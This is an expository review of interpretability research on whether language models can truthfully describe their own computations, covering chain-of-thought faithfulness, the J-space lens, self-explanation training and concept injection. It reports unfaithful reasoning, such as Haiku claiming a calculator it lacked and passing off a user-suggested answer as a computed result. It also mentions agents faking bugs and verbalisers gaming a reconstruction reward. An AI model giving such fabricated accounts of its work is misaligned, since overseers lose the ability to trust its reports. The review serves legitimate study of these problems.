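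The most informative control came from another experiment, which looked for a direction in the residual stream that encodes the expert's choice. For each question, Eftekharizadeh recorded the activations once with the expert naming option X and once with the expert naming another wrong option, X′. The differences, pooled over many questions, gave a direction *v* for each pair of options. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions accounted for about 95% of the variation in the differences for questions not used to find them. The intervention then removed from the residual stream *h* whatever lay along the direction (with *v* scaled to length 1):

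*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

If the explanation depends on which option the expert named, this intervention should shift the model's prediction for the explanation's first word towards what it would have been had the expert named X′. It did, but by only 0.28% of the distance that changing the cue itself would have shifted it. This was still reliably more than the shift from removing a random direction with the same statistical properties as the activations.

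Eftekharizadeh instead scrambled the labels, randomly shuffling which options the expert had supposedly named for each question used in the fitting. The same procedure then found new directions from the same activations. These directions should no longer encode the expert's choice, so if the original effect depended on that choice, removing them should do much less. Removing them still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, whereas a rule fixed in advance required strong evidence that the share was below half. The two sets of edits were about the same size, so larger changes to the activations don't explain the result. Shuffling also alters which pairs of options the procedure compares, so the control is not perfect, but it revealed a problem that the random direction had not.

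None of the three main models passed. Llama-3.2-1B did pass one version of the test, in which the intervention replaced the information instead of removing it. But in that version, the edit along the true direction was roughly three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one, so the size of the edit could explain the result.

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the explanations' use of the cue is "not established", and this caution is justified because the experiment could have missed such use. The interventions changed one position at a time along straight lines, so they would miss information that the model encodes in a more complicated way or spreads over several positions. The experiment also used the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read, which may not be where an explanation would use it.

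Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), says Claude seems "to be unaware" of its strategies for mental arithmetic. Haiku's description of its method was false, but that doesn't show that its explanation drew nothing from the circuit. The "6 + 9" in its reply could have come from the lookup feature, or Haiku could have reread the digits in the question. Nobody has published an intervention that would distinguish these two possibilities.

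### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku described carrying the 1 after it had already answered 95, so the description can't have affected the answer. A chain of thought can affect the answer but may still be unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues traced one faithful and two unfaithful examples in Haiku.

In the faithful example, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 to solve a problem. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which matches its written reasoning. When the researchers varied the answer suggested by the user, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always found that the square root of 64 was 8 and ended with the correct answer.

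The other two examples needed the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and the model seems to have guessed, though it could have done a calculation in parts of the model that the graph doesn't capture.

In the last example, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would give the user's answer, and Haiku wrote 0.8. (With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755.) The graph showed that Haiku got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5, but its written reasoning presented the number as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning consistently ended at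 the new one. Lindsey and colleagues chose these problems with a clear idea of what they would find, so the examples don't show how common such reasoning is.

Even the faithful chain of thought is an incomplete self-report, because it doesn't describe the forward passes that produce each written step. Haiku correctly gave the square root of 64 as an intermediate result, but didn't describe how the network found that it is 8. If Haiku had written out column addition before answering, it might well have used its lookup feature to get from 6 + 9 to 15.

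Carrying the 1 could then have been a real step, because the model can read the carry from the text when it produces later tokens. Dalton's experiments with Olmo-3-7B support this. When Dalton stopped the fully trained model from attending to its own earlier statements about carries, its predictions for later text changed more than when Dalton blocked randomly chosen statements. Versions from earlier in training also answered more accurately when Dalton gave them the fully trained model's written reasoning. So the model could use a written carry, although Dalton had been unable to control the carry inside the model.

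Written reasoning also tends to mention influences that the final answer leaves out. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched the reasoning and final answers of reasoning models for keywords that acknowledged a hint. These keywords appeared in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and in 99.3% of the reasoning texts and 79.9% of the final answers for Qwen3.5-27B. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can mention a hint without saying that it followed it.

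Reading the reasoning closely does not reliably reveal unfaithful steps. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared two detectors, a language model that judged the reasoning text and a classifier that used the activations behind it. On reasoning by a Qwen3 model, the language model's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.444 to 0.673 over five sets of problems, where guessing gives 0.5. The classifier averaged 0.749. However, most of the problems came from a benchmark that labels reasoning as unfaithful based on visible signs, so the classifier learned to predict labels that nobody had checked against a procedure recovered from the model.

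## Why the report and the procedure come apart

Haiku said it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but it had used two parallel paths. Such a mismatch could have several causes. The model may have learned to add and to explain addition from different material. It may have no access to the procedure when it generates the explanation. Or it may hold its results in a form that it can't readily put into words. All of these could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about which reports a model can get right.

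### Learning to add and learning to explain

Anthropic tentatively suggested that the mismatch comes from training. Haiku learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn mental arithmetic without such guidance, so it develops its own strategies. Lindsey and colleagues give the same account.

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent changes the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Suppose the training text contains "36 + 59 = 95". Any change that makes "95" more probable reduces the error, so two parallel paths can work just as well as column addition. If a teacher explains the sum elsewhere in the text, the network also reduces its error by predicting the teacher's words, such as "carry the 1", which accurately describe how the teacher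 adds. This training never compares the network's explanations with its circuits.

The account is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have tested two of its predictions. The first is that Haiku would still describe column addition if researchers disabled its estimate of the answer's size. The second is that a model's descriptions would be less consistent for skills that people rarely explain in writing, because there would be no standard explanation to imitate. In Eftekharizadeh's results, models swayed by an expert's opinion argued for the merits of their answer, as people defending a multiple-choice answer usually do. This fits the account, but a model with no access to the cause of its answer would probably write the same thing.

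Different origins also can't fully explain the mismatch, because a network could learn two abilities separately and still connect them. Training may even encourage some connections. When a written solution mentions that 4 + 17 is 21, a network that has already computed 21 can use that result to predict the text. Different methods can produce the same result, so a person's explanation and the network's computation can agree on the result, but they are much less likely to agree on the method. If this reasoning is right, imitating people could teach a model to report many of its intermediate results but do little to teach it to describe its own procedure.

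### What a later token can read

By the time Haiku explains its answer, the forward pass that produced "95" is over, but some of what happened in it is still available. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that attention lets a model retrieve any internal representation from earlier in the context if an earlier layer computed it.

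An attention head in layer 20 reads the residual stream at an earlier token as it was on entering layer 20, so it can't read anything that layer 25 wrote there. If a result first appears near the end of the network, only the last few layers at later tokens can read it, which leaves few layers in which to turn it into words. The answer itself doesn't have this limit because the model writes it down, and the written "95" then enters the network at the first layer.

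The weights are another matter. They determine how one activation leads to the next, but they are never among the numbers in the residual stream, so no attention head can copy them to a later token. This part of the argument is an inference from the transformer's design, and no experiment has tested it. For 36 + 59, it has the following consequences:

| What Haiku used | Where it is afterwards | What a later token could do |
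|---|---|---|
| The numbers 36 and 59 | In the text | Read them from the first layer onwards |
| "Near 92" and "ends in 5" | In the residual stream at the token before the answer | Copy them, in a later layer than the one that wrote them |
| The neurons that looked up 6 + 9 | Only in what they added to the residual stream | Infer from these traces that they were active |
| The connection from that lookup to "ends in 5" | In the weights | Infer it, at best |

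The network could partly infer its procedure from its intermediate results, just as a programmer who can see a program's variables at every step, but not its source code, can often guess what the program does. If a later token picked up both "near 92" and "ends in 5", the combination would be evidence against column addition, which doesn't use an estimate of the total. But to describe its procedure correctly, the network would also need weights that recognise this combination and link it to suitable words. Imitating teachers would not produce those weights, because teachers don't describe adding this way.

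Many methods can also give the same answer to a single sum. Looking up 6 + 9 in a memorised table and counting on nine from 6 both give a last digit of 5. Ameisen and colleagues had 10,000 sums and could reverse the sign of features to see what changed. At a later token, the model has only the sums in its context and can't intervene on its own features. It can run its procedure again on new numbers, but this only produces more answers and traces.

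The argument shows that the computation at a later token can directly access intermediate results but not the procedure that produced them. It doesn't prove that a model can never describe its procedure. Training on true descriptions could store them in the weights, and the model could then recall them as it recalls other facts, without examining its activations.

### Finding what a model is ready to say

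A model may be able to state a result and still never do so. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the representations that a model is poised to verbalise, meaning that it could put them into words if the context called for it. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they used a method called the Jacobian lens to examine which words would become more probable, either immediately or later in the text, if the residual stream were changed slightly at one point.

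Let *h*(*L*, *t*) be the residual stream at layer *L* and token *t*. A small change to it alters the final layer's vector at that token and at later ones. For small changes the relationship is close to linear, so a table of numbers can describe it. This table is the Jacobian, and each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number at layer *L*. Gurnee and colleagues average it:

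*J*(*L*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*L*, *t*)

The average covers every starting token *t*, every token *t′* from *t* onwards, and a thousand short passages of ordinary text. In a single passage, an activation might affect a word for reasons specific to that passage. Averaging over many passages leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model say that word.

To read an activation *h*, the researchers multiply it by *J*(*L*), then apply the model's usual rescaling step and unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. The method also gives each token its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the sums of a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, with positive weights. In their measurements, the J-space never accounted for more than 10%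 of the variation in the activations. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), distinguishes the J-space from a chain of thought because the words in it need never appear in the text.

### Swapping concepts inside and outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high on the lens's list. When they replaced the Soccer direction in the activations with an equal amount of the Rugby direction, the model said it had thought of rugby.

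This shows that the J-space affects reports, but other parts of the activations might affect them just as much. To test this, the researchers built a representation of each concept without using the lens, by recording the activations after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split this representation into a part inside the J-space, which typically held only 6% to 7% of its variation, and a part outside. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part scaled to the same size. The smaller effect vanished when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

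The lens picks out directions by their effect on output words, so some difference was expected. More surprisingly, the same directions matter even when the model never outputs the word. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. Over 90 such questions, swapping the part of the unstated concept inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, against 28% for the part outside it. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers kept the J-space fixed.

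Another experiment is evidence against the idea that models merely imitate human explanations. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. While the model processed the question, they added a direction to its activations, such as the one for "lightning". In most trials, the model later named the right concept. The word was not in the text, so the model could not have produced it by imitation alone. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content between tokens reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not reduce it. In practice, the model can therefore use activations from earlier tokens when it processes later ones, at least when the information is in J-space.

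What a model learns to say can also affect how it behaves. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, on reports about work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the directions for ethical words raised it to 0.22. Training on explanations can therefore change the processing behind other behaviour, so the report and the procedure are less separate than their origins might suggest.

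### A character count that stays out of the report

To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to track the length of the current line and work out whether the next word will fit. If earlier lines end at around 50 characters and the current one has reached 46, an eight-letter word belongs on the next line. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarise earlier research which found that models keep a count of the characters in each word and a running total for the line, because both help to predict the line break.

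Gurnee and colleagues used eleven passages of this kind to see when the count enters the J-space. The model either continued the text, stated the count, or gave the first letter of the count written as a word. The researchers then repeated each task while swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. One passage gave these results:

| Task | Normal answer | Numbers in the J-space | Answer after the swap |
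|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Breaks the line at about the right column | None | Same line break |
| State the count | 46 | At 20 tokens | 65 |
| Give its first letter | F | At more than 20 tokens | S |

The model performed all three tasks correctly on nearly every passage, so it had the count each time. But the count entered the J-space only when the model had to state it or do something new with it.

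The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because the J-space contained no numbers during that task and the swap had very little to act on. A similar experiment with eight passages in various languages avoids this problem, because the name of the language was in the J-space whatever the task. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the wrong language and translated "hello" as "Bonjour", but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. That routine task evidently relied on another copy of the information.

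Bringing a count into the J-space doesn't always work well. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to count silently while reading. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" alongside 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true length ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the wording of the instruction. And when the model does answer "46", it reports the total but not how it counted.

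### The steps of a longer calculation

The J-space can also hold several results from one calculation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, in the order the calculation requires. 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network and 42 at about 79%, while 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

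Activation patching confirmed that the model was using these numbers. Replacing the representation of 21 with that of another number changed the answer accordingly at around 71% of the network's depth, but not much earlier or later. Replacing 42 worked at around 79%, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

Together with the line-length experiment, this suggests that intermediate results can become reportable when a model is asked for them, but nobody has shown the same for the operation that leads from one result to the next. Gurnee and colleagues do not draw this distinction themselves.

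One qualification is that the name of an operation can enter the J-space. When the researchers traced the same calculation in Sonnet 4.5, they found the words "mult" and "doubled" as well as the three numbers. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7, so the word's direction affected what the model did next. But "doubled" identifies only the operation, not the method used to carry it out. The word would be equally true of a network that looked up twice 21 in a memorised table and of one that rotated a point around a circle.

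The first addition, 4 + 17, was even less visible. Swapping the direction for either number had almost no effect on the answer, so the model apparently added them outside the J-space and only the total, 21, appeared in it. Adding 36 and 59, which Haiku misdescribed, is the same kind of step.

Researchers can see more of such a step because they can apply the lens to weights as well as activations. Gurnee and colleagues did this with features for two-digit addition like those Lindsey and colleagues had described. One feature is active when a sum ends in 95. Its input weights respond to numbers ending in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, and its output weights promote numbers ending in 95. The researchers could see this step, which joins the two paths, without running the model on any sums. A model answering a question has no comparable way to read its own weights. But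 the feature's inputs seem to be in a form related to words the model could say, so with the right question, the model might be able to report that its answer ended in 5 and was close to 95, even if it couldn't say how it combined the two.

To show that an operation is reportable, researchers would need two runs that pass through the same results by different methods. For example, a model might get from 21 to 42 by doubling in one run and by adding 21 to 21 in the other. If the model's description changed with the method, the description would reflect more than the results.

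### What the lens can miss

The lens may be a poor instrument for finding procedures. It has one direction per token, so it can display only concepts that a single token can name. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A method such as "estimate the total and look up the last digit separately" has no single-token name, so a model could be ready to describe it without the lens showing it. Gurnee and colleagues developed two extensions for longer words and phrases. One requires researchers to choose the vocabulary in advance. The other needs no fixed vocabulary, but researchers have to train two extra models to use it.

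The lens also produces an unstructured list. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not how the model relates them. A procedure consists largely of such relations, including which result comes first and what the model does with it next. So if procedures don't appear in the lens's lists, that is only weak evidence that models can't report them.

Its results for numbers are mixed too. In one test, the researchers swapped one concept for another and checked whether the answers to several questions changed to match. Replacing France with China, for instance, should change the capital, the language and the continent. At normal strength, this worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not align with the directions for the corresponding words. Either possibility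 is a reason to be careful about applying the findings to arithmetic, although swapping numbers did work in the line-length experiment and in the longer calculation.

The lens's lists make little sense in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could say or whether the lens fails to detect what is there.

### Objections from the science of consciousness

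Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of how information becomes conscious in the human brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

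Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. They wrote their commentary after several discussions with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the research, and some of their objections led to new experiments.

One objection is that information should enter a workspace in an all-or-nothing way. In response, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 38% of the way through settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 concepts was a lot, since human working memory is typically estimated to hold three or four items. Further tests suggested that many of the 25 are related words for the same idea, and that the J-space holds only one or two unrelated ideas per layer and about six in total. If so, a procedure with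 many parts might not fit in the J-space all at once.

Dehaene and Naccache's objection about feedback bears more directly on self-report. In the brain, loops between regions sustain the contents of the workspace. A transformer's forward pass has no loops, so the model seems at first unable to represent its own processing. They suggest that two things may make up for this: successive layers can act as successive steps, as they do in the longer calculation, and the model's output is fed back to it as input as it writes.

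Dehaene and Naccache also compare Haiku's false account of addition with the limits of human introspection. People can report slow, step-by-step thinking fairly well, but they often invent explanations for their other mental processes. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that models have a similar limitation, though they say the evidence is still thin. If they are right, a model should be better at listing the steps of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 than at explaining how it added 4 and 17. Gurnee and colleagues read those steps from the activations, so someone would still have to ask the model for its own account and compare the two.

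## Training models to describe their workings, and translating activations into words

A language model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people, and that training doesn't compare its explanations with its circuits. Some researchers try to address this gap by working out what happens inside a model and training it to give matching descriptions. Others leave the model unchanged and train a second network to translate its activations into English.

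Both approaches have produced accurate reports, but of different things, so it matters which one a study tested. A model may report a disposition (such as how it would have answered a slightly different question), a decision weight (how much some consideration counted in its choices), a concept that researchers planted in its activations, or what a feature responds to. None of these is the procedure the model used to add 36 and 59.

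### Interpretability results as training material

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used standard interpretability methods to answer questions about a model, then fine-tuned language models to give the same answers. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples.) In the paper, the target is the model under study, and the explainer is the model trained to answer questions about it. When a model explains itself, the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the target, and the target stays unchanged.

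They asked three types of question:

- What kinds of input activate a given direction at a given layer? If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- If an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces one in "Paris is the capital of", does the model's next word change, and to what?
- If a multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: B", would the model's answer change without the hint, and to what?

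The researchers found the right answers for the second and third types by running the experiment. The first type has no such simple check, so it relies on a second language model, the simulator, which uses a candidate description to predict how active the direction should be at each word of a text. The best description is the one for which the simulator's predictions correlate most closely with the real activations. To ask an explainer about a direction, the researchers insert the direction itself where a word's embedding would normally go.

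The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the test used 1,550 features that the explainers had not seen in training:

| Explainer | Agreement with the reference description | Correlation on unseen features | Correlation on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
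| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

Scores are out of 100. A language model judged the agreement in the first column, and its judgments matched people's about 81% of the time. Training clearly helped, and the trained copy did more than repeat the label of a similar feature. Its descriptions predicted the unseen features slightly better than the reference labels did (45.1 against 43.3), because the labels contain errors.

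Li and colleagues see these results as support for the privileged access hypothesis, which predicts that a model trained to explain its own computations will explain them more accurately than other models given the same training. Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of the field. But two models closely related to the target explained its features about as well as a copy of the target did. Llama-3-8B is a different model and received only the direction that the researchers inserted, so its success suggests that what matters is having activations similar to the target's. The larger Llama-3.1-70B improved greatly when the researchers first trained a conversion between its activations and the target's, which supports this reading. Li and colleagues also connect performance with similarity, but still describe the advantage as privileged access.

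In an earlier study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked models for judgments about language. They found that similarity between models largely explained any advantage a model had in reporting on itself, according to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026). *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a report caused by an internal state counts as introspection only if the model also has access that outsiders lack. By that standard, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features are accurate but not introspective, because Llama-3-8B could give them too.

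The differences were larger for the other two types of question. When the target was Qwen3-8B, a trained copy of it gave completely correct answers about patching 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. For the hints, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0% on patching and 8.9% on hints. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint mattered in about half.

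This comparison had only two explainers and no close relative of Qwen3-8B, so it can't show whether the advantage comes from being the same model or just a similar one. A copy of Qwen3-8B could also answer the question about hints without describing how Qwen3-8B reaches its answers. It could simply redo the multiple-choice question without the hint and check which option it favoured. Llama-3.1-8B could do the same, but it would more often favour a different option from Qwen3-8B and so predict it less well.

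Self-explanation also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached 71–89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen3-8B reached 24–66% of its own. This makes the method attractive for labelling features when training data is limited, whatever the reason for its advantage.

Each answer concerns one feature, one replaced activation or one hint. A description of how Haiku adds would have to include the connections among many such parts, such as the lookup for 6 + 9 feeding the feature for sums ending in 5. A model could describe both features correctly and still wrongly explain its addition as carrying the 1.

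### Predicting its own behaviour

The question about hints concerns a disposition, namely how the model would behave in a slightly different situation. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) extended this training beyond planted hints to mistakes and oddities that arise in ordinary use.

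In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two inputs *a* and *b*, it made this mistake once in 30 attempts, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently misled it. An automated system found thousands of such cases by sampling a model's responses, picking out unexpected behaviour and testing edits to the prompt.

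The researchers then trained models to predict the results. After answering, a model had to say whether renaming the inputs would have changed its description. The training also improved predictions on new cases, prompts from a different source and planted hints. Earlier methods had improved predictions less broadly. One cited by Karvonen and colleagues gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

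Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. The researchers explicitly do not claim that the models use introspection or privileged access. A model that has learned how misleading names affect language models in general could predict this mistake without examining itself. Even a correct explanation would identify only what influenced the answer, not how the network processed the names.

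### Decision weights and learned functions

Reports can become accurate without any training on reports. Atkinson and colleagues show this with a set-up from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025), in which a model learns to make choices for fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might be choosing between two washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. The researchers give him a random weight *p*ᵢ for each attribute, and the better machine is the one with the higher total

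*U*(*x*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is the machine's value for attribute *i* and the fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. The model sees only pairs of machines and the correct choices, never the weights. Afterwards the researchers estimate its weights from its choices and, in a separate conversation, ask it how heavily it weighted each attribute. Because the weights are random, common sense about washing machines is no help. The model can't consult its earlier choices either, since they are not in the conversation.

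Atkinson and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 100 characters. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only about 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to use the intended weights long before it could report them accurately. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose just as well but never reported the new weights accurately. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models tended to report the opposite of the weights they used, which the researchers can't fully explain.

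The researchers then looked for what had changed inside Qwen3-32B by removing the trained adjustments layer by layer. The later version depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. The researchers suggest that the preferences had moved to where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could use them. A second experiment, on the 14-billion-parameter model, supports this. That model reported its weights badly after ordinary training, but markedly better when only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers were allowed to change. This fits the earlier point about attention, that when a result first appears late in the network, few layers remain to turn it into words.

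A model's report could be accurate even if the model used one set of weights for choosing and a separate set, which happened to match, for describing. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character, with one model in each pair reporting its weights accurately and the other inaccurately. They compared how much each trained component contributed to the choices with how much it contributed to the reports. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Switching on only the components that mattered most for one task also restored far more of the other task in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlap, so one model's score can't establish whether its reports are accurate, but the results are good evidence that accurate reports often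 draw on the same stored preferences as the choices.

This is the strongest evidence among these results of a link between a skill and a report of it. But the model reports a set of numbers that summarises its choices, and two networks that make the same choices have the same numbers, even if they use different calculations to compare washing machines.

The same distinction applies to functions. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained models on individual input-output examples of an unnamed function and found that the models could state the function. Suppose someone trained a language model on sums mod 113 and it then said, "I add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more." That would be a true and useful statement of what the model computes. But we couldn't use it to work out how the model computes the answer, because it would be equally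 true of a network that rotates points around a circle, a network that averages two points on it, and a table listing all 12,769 answers.

### Reporting an injected concept

Weights and functions show up in behaviour, so a model might learn to describe them from the same examples that taught it the behaviour. Injected concepts, such as the "lightning" that Gurnee and colleagues added to a model's activations, avoid this problem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected the difference between a model's activations on text in capital letters and its activations on a control text. Claude Opus 4.1, which had been told that researchers might inject a "thought", replied that it had noticed one and associated it with loudness or shouting.

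Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did this about 20% of the time when the injection was at the right layer and strength. The reply mentioned an injected thought before any of the model's words could have revealed the concept, so the model wasn't inferring it from its own output. Lindsey warns that other details in the replies may be invented. For example, the experiment could not confirm the model's description of the injected thought as "overly intense".

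Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that causal influence must not pass through the model's own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state as its own before putting it into words. Without this last condition, an injection that only made the word "love" more likely would count as introspection whenever the user asked what the model was thinking about. The experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

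Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can use its past activations to decide if an output was its own. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and on the next turn the model called it an accident. But when they also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model was evidently using those earlier activations, though only to decide whether it had meant to produce the word.

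Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how a model reports an injected concept. They gave three open models a text with ten labelled positions and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the position's label or "none". The models named the correct position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions, but the researchers had selected these concepts because the models located them well. The models also raised false alarms. With shuffled digits as labels, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

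The model's reports depend in large part on two small groups of attention heads. Gate heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports an injection at all. In a later layer, one or two router heads help select the position it reports. When Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the second position. Restoring the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed the report, even when the router heads' outputs still encoded the position.

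Some critics think this is only a general detector of anomalies. Zou and colleagues respond that detecting a change in one's own activations can count as introspection if it meets Lindsey's conditions. The models could not find the position when the change was a random direction of the same size, so they were not responding to just any disturbance. Still, the models only had to report where the change was, and a correct report doesn't reveal the procedure that produced it. The researchers had to discover the gate and router heads by patching.

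Injected concepts are also unusually convenient to study, because researchers know exactly what they put in and when. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied states that arise in conversation. They trained probes for four states, such as being happy rather than sad, and asked eight models to rate each state from 0 to 9. Where a rating was significantly and positively related to its probe, the probe's reading before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating, while the reading after the question explained 13.6%. Asking for a rating shifted the probe reading by about three standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. Most ratings were at least as closely related to the probe for some other state as to their own. A model's rating of its own happiness is therefore poor evidence of its state before anyone asked.

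### Translating activations into English

An outside translator can put a model's activations into words without asking the model anything. The most ambitious so far is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built for several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter code, then tries to rebuild the input from that code. Here the input is an activation and the code is English text.

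It works in four steps:

1. The researchers record an activation *h* from one layer of the target model, usually about two thirds of the way through.
2. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the target, receives *h* in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short passages about it.
3. A reconstructor, a copy of the target cut off at the same layer, reads only those passages and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation.
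4. Training reduces the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the text, and the verbaliser receives a higher reward when its text leads to a better estimate.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

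This reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true, and in early attempts some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore first train both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, which alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of those summaries. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

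The descriptions often get details wrong. For example, they may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and trusting a claim more when it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

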